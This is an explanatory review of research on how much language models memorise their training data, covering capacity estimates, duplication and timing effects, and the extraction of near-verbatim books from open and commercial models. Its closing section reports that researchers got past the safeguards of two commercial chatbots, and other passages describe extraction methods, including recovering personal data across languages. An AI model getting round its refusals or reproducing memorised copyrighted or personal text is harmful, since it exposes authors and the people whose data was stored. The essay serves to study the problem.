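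Preserving a passage's meaning added surprisingly little to memorisation. When Shilov and colleagues replaced 10 tokens with words that fitted the context, each copy contributed 0.65 as much to memorisation as an exact copy, against 0.54 when the replacements were random. Full paraphrases contributed between 0.13 and 0.34, depending on which model wrote them. GPT-4o's paraphrases contributed the most, and they also kept the most of the original wording. Copies with 15 tokens replaced at random contributed more than any of the paraphrases, even though that many random replacements badly damage the sense. Shilov and colleagues used models with at most a few billion parameters and added the passages to models that were already trained, so they leave open whether larger models trained from scratch rely more on meaning.

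Imperial College London's account of the research, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), describes colleagues on a confidential project who separately ask a chatbot for a better email summary, new slides and talking points. If the developer trains on these conversations, the model might piece the project together even though no two prompts are the same. This is plausible if everyone pastes in the same few paragraphs. If each person describes the project in their own words, the paraphrase results suggest that the model would memorise any particular text much less, though it might still learn what the project is.

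### Recognising a book in translation

A translation can share almost no tokens with the original, so it is a good way to separate wording from content. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) machine-translated passages from 20 English novels into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian. They could find no published translation of those books in any of the six. GPT-4o named the right book and author for 69.4 per cent of the new translations. When the researchers hid a character's name and asked for it, GPT-4o was right only 6.3 per cent of the time.

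The first result shows that the model has a good deal of information about these novels, but not that it could reproduce them word for word. Someone who had read only a detailed summary of *Alice in Wonderland* would recognise the rabbit and the tea party in any language they could read. Srivastava and colleagues describe naming the book as a more passive kind of knowledge than recalling its words. Shuffling the words in published translations lowered accuracy by only about 7 per cent, even though word order is essential to reproducing a passage.

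Even correct guesses of the hidden names are weak evidence of memorised wording. A model that has identified the book can guess the name of a main character, although the researchers limited how often common names came up. Cooper and colleagues list the 2023 study that introduced this test among those whose matches are too short to support a claim of memorisation.

Srivastava and colleagues did not ask for continuations in the six new languages, because there was no correct text to compare them with. Such a test could still be informative. If a model were given one translated sentence and produced the next page of the novel in Yoruba, sentence by sentence and in order, knowing a plot summary could not explain it. The weights would have to hold the passage in considerable detail, as Copilot's weights did when it wrote the *Quake* function with French names.

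### Where stored wording gives way to learned facts

The case furthest from exact copying is a model that answers questions about a document without reproducing any of its language. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls this factual memorisation and tests it with questions about facts that the model could have learned only from its training documents. Models very often learn such facts without memorising any of the documents word for word.

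Outside such experiments, a fact usually has many sources. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes earlier research that compared a model's output probabilities with how often related phrases occurred in its training data. The two were clearly linked for factual questions and less so for reasoning tasks. A model that can give Fitzgerald's birthplace has probably learned it from hundreds of pages, so its answer doesn't show whether it holds the text of any one of them.

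If a model's output matches a document only in its facts, the match doesn't support the claim that the document is stored. Support has to come from details that the facts leave open, such as the choice of words, the order of the sentences or an arbitrary constant in a piece of code. To test for this directly, someone could write several new accounts of the same events, at the same length and in the same style, and check whether the model gives the real document a much higher probability than the new ones. If it doesn't, a correct answer about the events supports only the claim that the model learned about them.

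That weaker claim can still matter. If a fact occurs in just one training document, a model that knows it must have been influenced by that document, and its answer may reveal that the document was in the training data. Being influenced by a document and revealing that it was in the training data are two of the four senses of "contain". A wrong answer proves little, however. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that harmlessly rewording a question can change a model's answer, and it tests the same facts under several names for the same person or thing.

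A model can't output some facts, such as a person's email address, without reproducing the exact string. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) proposes that a model may store the link between a name and an address independently of language. If so, a prompt in another language could retrieve an address that appeared only in English training text, even if the model couldn't reproduce any of the surrounding sentences.

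## How much text can weights hold?

Extraction tests find some of what a model has memorised, but they can't put an upper limit on the total. The size of the weights file sets that limit, because a file of a given size can hold only so much information. Researchers have tried to measure how much of that space a model can fill with its training data.

### Prediction as compression

Any program that predicts text well can also compress it. Suppose a model has read "There are" and the next three tokens are "few people in". The ideal code for each of these tokens is −log₂(p) bits long, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token, so likelier tokens get shorter codes.

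| Token | Probability | Code length |
|---|---|---|
| few | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| people | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| in | 1/2 | 1 bit |

With the model, the three tokens take 6 bits to encode. Without it, picking each one from a vocabulary of 32,000 would take about 15 bits, or 45 in all.

Arithmetic coding comes very close to this ideal. It starts with the line from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next token a stretch as long as its probability. "Few" gets an eighth of the line, "people" gets a quarter of that eighth, and "in" gets half of that quarter, leaving a stretch 1/64 as long as the line. Any number inside that stretch identifies all three tokens, and writing one down takes about six binary digits. Someone with the same model can divide the line the same way and read the tokens back.

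*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that the error developers reduce in training is the number of bits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions, so training a language model also trains a compressor. A memorised passage takes very few bits to encode. If the model gives each of fifty tokens a probability of 0.99, all fifty together take less than one bit.

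Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3 per cent of its original size. The common compression program gzip reached 32.3 per cent. But decompressing the Chinchilla version requires the model, and when the researchers included its weights, at two bytes per parameter, the total was about 140 times the size of the original text.

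Compressing Wikipedia to 8.3 per cent of its size does not show that the other 91.7 per cent is stored in Chinchilla's weights. The researchers supplied the text, and the 83-megabyte compressed file records everything that the model failed to predict. Without that file, the model would generate different text. Chinchilla also compressed pieces of photographs to less than half their size and recorded speech to about a fifth, beating PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and sound. It had trained mainly on text and had almost certainly never seen those pictures or recordings. It could compress them because it could predict the rest of each sample fairly well from the beginning.

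Lemley and Cooper likewise write that a good compressor is not "a lossless archive of its training data". Chinchilla was trained on Wikipedia, so memorised articles may account for some of its success at compressing Wikipedia text, but the compression rate can't show how much.

### Filling small models with random text

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured storage separately by using sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Knowing one sequence doesn't help predict another. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. If a trained model can encode a sequence in 300 bits, the other 404 must be in its weights.

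Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on larger and larger collections of these sequences. The number of stored bits rose with the amount of data and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 complete sequences. Across the models, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 binary digits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so the extra digits stored very little. They call their measurements a lower bound, since training may not find the best way to use the weights.

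Real text is more difficult, because a model can shorten a sentence's code by learning English as well as by storing the sentence. Their example is a training passage that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that can do arithmetic will predict the answer whether or not it has seen it before. They therefore compare the trained model with a reference model, which has learned from much more text and stands in for general knowledge of the language:

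memorised bits = log₂(p(trained model) / p(reference model)), or 0 if this is negative

If the reference model needs 160 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 100, the trained model has memorised 60 bits of it. The matched comparison described earlier runs different passages through one model, whereas this method runs one passage through two models. The weakness of this method is that the reference model was also trained on these passages, so it counts any wording that both models have memorised as general knowledge.

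Morris and colleagues applied the method to deduplicated web text. As they added data, memorisation rose until it filled the model's capacity, then fell, because general patterns now improved predictions more than the details of single passages did. With enough data, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. This doesn't conflict with the extraction of a whole novel from Llama 3.1 70B, a far larger model whose training data was less strictly deduplicated.

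### Facts take less room than wording

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured facts instead of wording. They invented up to 20 million people, such as Anya Briar Forger, born on October 2, 1996, and generated biographies of them from sentence templates. A person's sex, birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer together carry about 47.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only these bits and the bits in the names, not stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance".

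Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits of facts per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were irrelevant text, the models stored only a twentieth as much about facts that appeared 100 times.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more facts than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites another group's much less optimistic estimate, that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database, in 100 passes through the data. The two estimates cover different facts and different amounts of training, but they are too far apart for either to be much use as a precise limit. Even a model that stores every fact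 in an encyclopedia may be unable to recite any of its articles.

### Why the estimates differ

A third group reported a much lower figure, 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits each. The second most common string appeared half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on.

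Part of the difference from Morris's result comes from the scoring. Nguyen and colleagues credited the model with all 100 bits of a string once it predicted 90 per cent of them correctly, and with none below that, whereas Morris and colleagues also counted partial memorisation. Nguyen's training runs were also much shorter, at most about 50 million sequences compared with about two billion in Morris's, so the rarest strings came up only about 40 times. Nguyen and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why larger models memorise faster, and they say their estimate may depend on the threshold, the training method, the mix of common and rare strings, and the design of the model.

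Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, found that measured capacity depends on how long a model is trained and on where an adapter is attached. They used Morris's method on a model with 2.2 million parameters and measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, but 3.95 after 256,000. They then froze the model and trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that people often share as a separate file. Most adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Two adapters of almost the same size stored 2.03 and 3.06 bits per trainable parameter when they modified different parts of the network.

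An adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. The network's outputs were so weak that no token could have a probability above about 2 per cent. When Tan and colleagues added one trainable number to scale up the outputs, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, so the network's weak outputs had limited the first figure, not the adapter's capacity. Other low figures could have a similar cause. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for models that memorised random labels, and describes its maxima as amounts the models achieved, not as upper limits.

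These experiments all give a model little or nothing to do but memorise, and ordinary training may use much less of its capacity. Tan and colleagues trained the same kind of adapter to add three-digit numbers, either on worked answers or with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct attempts. At the same accuracy, training on worked answers stored about three times as much information about the particular examples.

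None of these figures was measured on a frontier model. The largest model in Morris's random-text experiments had 20 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 70B has 3,500 times as many. Lemley and Cooper warn that readers can easily mistake "3.6 bits" for a fact about language models in general, and Morris and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to other data, designs or training methods. The best reason to extrapolate is that stored information grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in all four studies that varied the size of the whole model.

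### A storage calculation

Consider a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, which is about the scale of Llama 3.1 70B.

- **Capacity:** 70 billion parameters × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits, or about 31 gigabytes.
- **Training data:** 15 trillion tokens × 4 bytes = 60 trillion bytes, or 60 terabytes.

The figure of 4 bytes is approximate. According to *Parameter Golf* (2026), a token stands for about 3.7 bytes of text when the vocabulary has 8,192 tokens, and Llama 3's much larger vocabulary has longer tokens. (Morris and colleagues give the size of 15 trillion tokens as about 7 terabytes, but that would be less than half a byte per token, which is too small for uncompressed text.)

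On these numbers, the training data is about 1,900 times as large as the capacity of the weights. This somewhat overstates the gap, because text can be compressed. If the text shrank to 8.3 per cent of its original size, as Wikipedia did when compressed with Chinchilla, 60 terabytes would become about 5, which is still about 160 times the capacity of the weights. The true gap is smaller still, because a passage that occurs a thousand times needs to be stored only once.

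The conclusion that the weights cannot hold most of their training data doesn't depend on the 3.6 figure. Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, which makes the file 140 gigabytes. Even if training could use every bit to store text, the file would hold less than 3 per cent of the compressed data. No experiment has come close to that efficiency, and the model would have no room left for anything else.

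The same arithmetic applies to image generators. Lemley and Cooper quote Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, who in 2022 described the company's Stable Diffusion model as 100 terabytes of images "squished" into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. He put the number of images at two billion, which works out to one or two bytes per image, less than a single uncompressed colour pixel usually takes.

These averages are a poor guide to how much a model stores of any particular work, because it can store a great deal about one passage and nothing about the next. If a model instead divided 252 billion bits equally among 15 trillion tokens, each 50-token passage would get less than one bit, and nobody could extract anything. At roughly 4 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens, about the length of the first *Harry Potter* book, takes 400,000 bits (50 kilobytes), which is less than two millionths of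 the estimated capacity. The weights could hold a thousand such novels in full and have more than 99 per cent of their capacity left.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on more random sequences than would fit, the models divided their capacity almost equally among the sequences. With real text, the models stored far more about some passages than about others. One model with 20 million parameters, trained on more text than it could hold, could reproduce an entire Japanese passage from a single token. The mismatch in size between weights and training data is therefore a good argument against the claim that weights contain all their training data, but it doesn't refute a novelist's claim that they contain her book.

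### A blurry picture with sharp regions

In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the writer Ted Chiang (2023) compared the chatbot to a JPEG, an image file that saves space by discarding fine detail. In his view, ChatGPT keeps much of the information on the web, but anyone looking for an exact sequence of bits will find only an approximation.

His essay opens with a photocopier at a German construction company. In 2013 workers copied a floor plan that showed three rooms, of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy labelled all three as 14.13. The wrong numbers were as easy to read as the right one. A chatbot's approximations are similarly hard to notice because they come in grammatical sentences.

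The blurry JPEG comparison fits *Sandman Slim*, which Llama 3.1 70B only imitated in Lemley and Cooper's experiment, but not *Harry Potter*, which the model reproduced almost word for word. Cooper and Grimmelmann therefore amend the comparison, writing that "not all parts of the JPEG are equally or completely blurry". The compression loses nothing when a model has memorised a passage exactly, and very little when it has memorised a close variant.

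A model's weights are better compared to a photograph that is mostly out of focus but has a few patches sharp enough to read. Someone reading the model's output can't tell whether a passage was memorised or invented, since invented prose can be just as fluent. The storage calculation limits how much text the weights can memorise, but we can't use it to predict which text that will be.

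## Which training data ends up memorised?

A model is more likely to memorise a passage if the training data contains many copies of it, especially if the model is large and the copies appear late in training. Researchers first noticed parts of this pattern in trained models and have since tested it by adding text to the training data.

### Model size, copies and prompt length

Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested the GPT-Neo models, which range from 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were all trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of text. Because a random sample would contain too few heavily repeated passages to study, they chose about 500,000 passages with equal numbers at each level of repetition, so that as many occur 724 to 861 times as occur 6 to 8 times. They gave each model all but the last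 50 tokens of a passage and counted a success if greedy decoding produced those 50 tokens exactly.

The success rate rose with the size of the model, the number of copies and the length of the prompt. All three relationships were log-linear, so multiplying any of these quantities by a given factor added a fixed number of percentage points. A tenfold increase in model size raised the rate by 19 percentage points, or nearly 6 points for each doubling. For the largest model, lengthening the prompt from 50 tokens to 450 raised the rate from 33 to 65 per cent, or about 10 points for each doubling. The models rarely completed passages with only a few copies, but completed those with hundreds much more often.

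Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen. To measure this effect, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent. Larger versions of GPT-2 did no better than smaller ones, so better prediction of unseen text can't explain the trend in GPT-Neo.

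Unlike the other two factors, a longer prompt only brings out text that is already in the weights. Recall also depends on which part of the document the prompt comes from. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found that models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters recalled the opening of a repeated excerpt much better than later passages. A test that prompts only from the middle of a document may therefore miss some of what a model has memorised.

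The percentages above come from a sample full of repeated text. In a random sample, the largest GPT-Neo model completed only 7 per cent of passages even with prompts of 950 tokens, compared with 4 per cent for the smallest and 2 per cent for GPT-2. In Meta's OPT family, larger models also memorised more, but an OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. OPT's training data overlapped with the Pile but had fewer duplicates and a different mix of sources, and Carlini and colleagues could not tell which difference was responsible.

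### Removing duplicates

If copies cause memorisation, removing them should reduce it. Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in 2022 that C4, a widely used collection of web pages, contained one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original collection and on versions without duplicates. Carlini and colleagues later tested these models on passages that had fewer than 35 copies in the original collection. The model trained on that collection completed 3.6 per cent of the passages, compared with 1.2 per cent for a model trained without exact repeats.

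Deduplication did not reduce memorisation of passages that had more than about 100 copies. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the software missed some near-copies, since any program fast enough to process hundreds of gigabytes has to use a simple definition of a duplicate. Missed near-copies matter because an altered copy can contribute more than half as much to memorisation as an exact one, as Shilov and colleagues found.

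Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel, also in 2022, counted how often training passages turn up in text that models generate freely. A passage with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. This relationship is much steeper than the log-linear one, but they did not test whether a model can complete a passage when prompted with part of it.

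### Does a model need to memorise rare examples?

Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that some memorisation is necessary for good accuracy, so cleaner data would not eliminate it. Suppose that a program learns to name birds from 10,000 labelled photographs, and 2,000 of them are each the only picture of their species. If each of those species makes up about one in 10,000 of the photographs the program later has to name, ignoring all 2,000 would lower its accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. A single picture isn't enough to distinguish a rare bird from a common one with the wrong label, so the program has to memorise both. Feldman showed mathematically that this holds for data with a "long tail", in which rare kinds together make up a large share of all cases.

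The argument is about labels rather than exact wording. By analogy, a language model may have to learn the name of a rare disease from the only page that mentions it, but it could do so without being able to reproduce the page word for word. Much of the text that models do reproduce isn't rare. Carlini and colleagues found that the passages every GPT-Neo model had memorised were mostly code snippets and heavily duplicated text such as software licences.

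Language models may also rarely memorise the wording of passages that appear only a few times in their training data. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026) studied passages that the Pythia models complete correctly for 32 tokens. For each passage, they recorded the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and trained a program to sort the records. The program could distinguish recall of heavily repeated text from guesses based on a pattern in the prompt. But passages with five or fewer copies and no obvious template didn't form a separate group. One such passage was a list of file names in which each line mostly repeated the one before. Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorisation after a few exposures may be an illusion, although their evidence from sorting attention records is indirect.

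### Hubble: planting text at random

Researchers can't establish for certain from finished models that repeated copies cause memorisation. A passage that occurs 500 times in the Pile is more likely to be a licence or a table than one that occurs twice, and may be easier to predict for that reason. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) solved this problem by randomly choosing how many copies of each passage to include.

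Researchers trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each model, they trained a second one on the same web text plus planted material, which included extracts from books, recent Wikipedia articles, invented biographies, court records, chats and test questions. They randomly chose whether to insert each passage 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, they removed 7,540 web documents that matched planted passages.

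They then compared the probability per token that a model gave to planted passages with the probability it gave to passages assigned zero copies. Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen planted passage has a higher probability than a randomly chosen zero-copy passage. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect separation. All the models in the table were trained on 500 billion tokens, and the book extracts come from little-read titles in Project Gutenberg, a free online library.

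| Copies planted | Book extracts, 1B model | Book extracts, 8B model | Biographies, 8B model | Same book extracts, 8B twin that never saw them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.486 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.495 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.540 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.545 |

Scores for the twin that never saw the extracts vary by chance between 0.486 and 0.545. The 8B model's score of 0.539 for extracts with one copy falls inside that range, so this test found no clear sign that a single copy had affected the model. With 64 copies the separation was almost perfect. Each extract is 1,000 characters long, or about 250 tokens, so one copy makes up about one part in two billion of the training text, and even 64 copies make up only about one part in 31 million.

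A single copy can matter in other circumstances. Models trained on the smaller corpus answered questions from three of the planted tests more accurately when the corpus included one copy of the answers.

A model needs more copies of a passage to reproduce it than to show some sign of having been trained on it. The 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens gave a measurably higher probability to Wikipedia extracts with four copies, but it needed 16 copies to produce more exact reproductions than the twin. With 16 copies of a biography, the same model could almost always pick a missing detail from a list of candidates when prompted with the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when prompted with only the person's name.

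A book's popularity made little difference to how easily the models memorised extracts from it. Wei and colleagues had expected popular books to be memorised more easily, because the web discusses them more, but the 1B models showed no noticeable difference and the 8B models only a slight one. If larger models behave the same way, Llama 3.1 70B probably reproduces *Harry Potter* but not *Sandman Slim* because its training data held many more copies of Rowling's text, rather than because so many people write about her.

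### Dilution and timing

The planted text was the same in the 100-billion-token and 500-billion-token runs, so the copies were about five times as far apart in the larger corpus. On nearly all the tests, memorisation rose more slowly there as the number of copies increased. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend it to developers as a way to protect sensitive data.

Dilution works only if the number of copies of a text stays fixed while the corpus grows. That may be true of one patient's letter, but probably not of a famous novel, because a larger web crawl will also collect more copies and quotations of it.

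Timing had an even clearer effect. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens, planting the text only during one half or quarter of training. The model given the copies in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, on any of the measures used. Planting them in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading the same copies throughout training.

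Snapshots taken during training show that memorisation of passages that appeared 256 times rose while the model was training on the copies, peaked when the copies stopped, and then declined as training on other text kept changing the same weights. A model can therefore memorise a passage and later lose it. Wei and colleagues did not repeat the timing experiment with 8B models, which might forget more slowly. They describe all their measurements as lower bounds on what a model has memorised.

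### Why larger models need fewer copies

In the table, the 8B model separates book extracts with 16 copies about as well as the 1B model separates those with 64. Its greater capacity explains why it can memorise more passages in total, but not why it needs fewer copies of each.

In experiments with random strings of bits, Nguyen and colleagues found that models became better at memorising as training went on. Rarer strings tended to reach the threshold for memorisation later in training, so they needed fewer presentations. In the 12-layer models, the number needed was proportional to k^−0.7, where k is a string's rank from most to least common. The hundredth most common string needed about a fifth as many presentations as the tenth.

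In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings with new ones partway through training. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. Since the new strings had nothing in common with the old ones, the model must have learned something that helps it memorise any string. They call this meta-memorisation.

Their explanation is that one part of the network learns to summarise the bits so far in a way that identifies the string, and another part uses the summary to look up the next bit. The summarising part works equally well for new strings, and in a larger model it can pass on more information. To test this, they took a model that had trained on the new strings and restored the look-up part it had before that training. The hybrid recalled some of the old strings, which the retrained model had forgotten.

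After the change, their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some strings after a single presentation. The strings were random, the model had trained on nothing else, and a string counted as memorised once the model got 90 per cent of its bits right, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot memorises web pages it has seen once. They didn't measure how long the model remembered a string after one presentation, and both their models and the early-planting runs in Hubble forgot text that stopped appearing in training.

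### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning combines the conditions that increased memorisation in Hubble. It happens at the end of training, with little other text to dilute the data, and developers often train on a small dataset several times, which in effect duplicates each record. A 128-token record makes up a millionth of a fine-tuning set with a million such records, but only about one part in four billion of a 500-billion-token corpus. If the hospital described earlier trained its model on its correspondence five times, the woman's letter would appear five times in training, and the line at the foot of every appointment notice would appear five times for each letter that quotes it.

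A model can memorise text after a single training pass. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned several small models for one pass on a million 128-token sequences from each of six sources. They ignored sequences that the original model could already complete. Pythia 1.4B memorised 0.015 per cent of the sequences from general web pages, 2.6 per cent from computer code, 4.1 per cent from chatbot conversations and 4.6 per cent from the emails of the energy company Enron, which is about 300 times the rate for web pages.

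Repetition within the fine-tuning data explained much of what the models memorised. Borkar and colleagues compared memorised sequences with unmemorised ones that were equally easy for the original model to learn. In one comparison, on mathematical web pages, the eight-token runs in a typical memorised ending occurred 4,700 times in total elsewhere in the fine-tuning data, compared with 35 times for those in a typical unmemorised ending.

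Before fine-tuning a model, a developer can partly predict which records it will memorise. Borkar and colleagues trained a classifier on the results of one fine-tuning run, using measurements such as how much probability the original model assigned to each sequence and how quickly the model began to learn it. When they applied the classifier to new data, the 1 per cent of sequences it ranked as riskiest included more than 90 per cent of those the models memorised in web text, but fewer than 10 per cent in chatbot conversations.

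### From an average to a single document

Suppose a developer reports that a model has memorised 1 per cent of its training data. If 1 per cent of the passages are heavily repeated, the model could have memorised 90 per cent of those and only 0.1 per cent of the rest. The average would then greatly understate the chance that the model has memorised a widely copied software licence, and would overstate tenfold the chance that it has memorised a letter that occurs once.

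An average memorisation rate can also hide serious cases. The text planted in Hubble included hundreds of thousands of copies of biographies, chats and other passages, but all of it, copies included, made up only 0.016 per cent of the larger corpus. Even if the 8B model had memorised all of it, the overall rate would have risen by less than 0.02 percentage points.

Knowing how many copies of a document are in the training data helps predict whether a model has memorised it, but not with certainty. Carlini and colleagues found passages with thousands of copies that the largest GPT-Neo model failed to complete, though many of its attempts differed only in unimportant characters. They also found rare passages that it completed, mostly because the text was easy to continue. Memorisation can also vary within a document. The Hubble models revealed email addresses much more readily than occupations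 from the same biographies.

### Do these patterns hold for the largest models?

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, tested six families of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Within each family, the memorisation rate rose roughly log-linearly with model size. Between families, the rate differed by a factor of up to 100. It was nearly 10 per cent for StarCoder, which was trained only on code, and a small fraction of that for the first OLMo models. Chen and colleagues counted any exact 32-token completion as memorised and had no control passages, so some of StarCoder's 10 per cent may be predictable code that the model could complete without having memorised it.

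They also found that ordinary prose makes up a larger share of what larger models memorise. It accounted for 5.5 per cent of the memorised passages in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and 8.6 per cent in the 12-billion-parameter one. Code and other rigidly structured text made up most of the rest in both. A large model may therefore be more likely to memorise an author's prose than results from small models suggest.

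These effects probably run in the same direction in today's largest models, but the numbers can't be carried over directly. If the rate kept rising by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, a GPT-Neo model with about 2 trillion parameters would complete every passage in Carlini's sample, so the increase must slow at some point. Borkar and colleagues fitted a different curve to their fine-tuned models, which had up to 14 billion parameters. On that curve, a tenfold increase in size multiplies the memorisation rate by between 2.5 and 7, depending on the data, which also can't continue indefinitely.

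A passage needs more copies to be memorised when the corpus is larger. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble run. If only a passage's share of the corpus mattered, 64 copies in Hubble would correspond to 1,920 copies in Llama 3's data. But Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model is also almost nine times as large as the biggest Hubble model, and would presumably need fewer copies. Nobody has published an experiment that varies both corpus size and model size at that scale. Outsiders also can't count the copies, because the developers of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek don't release their training data, as Chen and colleagues point out.

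## How much has been recovered from real models?

Without access to a developer's training data, researchers can still test how much of a particular work a finished model will reproduce. Results range from nearly all of the work to none of it.

### Two hundred books, fourteen open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues took 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that Meta used to train its Llama models. They picked half at random, and the other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability of extracting the last 50 tokens (the suffix) given the first 50. They used the 0.1 per cent threshold mentioned earlier to decide which suffixes were extractable. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one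 extractable suffix.

As far as 50-token prompts could show, most of the 14 models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the most. Its coverage was below 2 per cent for most titles, but 96.3 per cent for the first *Harry Potter* book and 49.1 per cent for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, which was in the random half. The models reproduced almost nothing of Graham Greene's *The Third Man* except its copyright notice.

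When the researchers tested random passages from the whole of Books3 instead, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6 per cent of them. That figure is an average across books, but the model had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*.

Models of similar size also differed widely. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek's 67B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, had coverage of 3.9 and 5.8 per cent for *The Alchemist*. Among Meta's own models, later generations usually memorised more than earlier ones. With a stricter minimum probability of 1 per cent, coverage of *Harry Potter* was 25 per cent for Llama 1 65B and 91 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. If dilution were the only factor, the later model would have memorised less, because Meta trained it on far more text. Cooper and colleagues don't know why it memorised more, and they doubt that a few extra copies of each book could explain the whole increase.

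Longer prompts increased coverage of some books but hardly changed it for others. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but it did not reproduce long sections of the book with any length of prompt.

In all these tests, every prompt was genuine text from the book.

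### A whole novel from its opening words

To see whether a model could do without that help, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue. Their program used beam search to add 50 tokens at a time, prompting the model each time with up to 3,000 tokens of its most recent output. The only other text the program supplied was the chapter headings. The model tended to output an end-of-text token after each chapter, and the program replaced it with a line such as "CHAPTER THREE".

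The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. A word-by-word comparison scored it at 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting or spelling, such as "Mommy" for "Mummy", and the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

One difference between the model's output and the researchers' copy came from earlier editions of the book. In the first chapter of the output, Hagrid says that he would be "takin' Sirius his bike back", which looked invented but was the wording in editions printed before 2004. The publisher changed it because it conflicted with the plot of a later book.

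The same program also worked on part of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Given the first sentence of Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations", the model produced the first 68 per cent of the essay, about 10,000 words, almost verbatim.

Extraction failed on *Sandman Slim*, where the model produced an imitation of the novel, then returned to the opening paragraph and started again. Llama 3.1 70B is about six times the size of Pythia 12B, but its extra capacity made almost no difference for this book. In the 50-token test, with a minimum probability of 1 per cent, coverage was 0.38 per cent for Llama and 0.34 per cent for Pythia.

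### Commercial systems

A production system is harder to test because the researcher can't see the probabilities, has little control over the decoding rule and may run into filters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four such systems in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They supplied the opening of a book, asked for the exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request, but the researchers had to get past the safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

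The outputs were less exact than Llama's copy of *Harry Potter*, so the researchers counted a passage only if it matched the book almost word for word for at least 100 words and came in the right order. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the models could continue its opening.

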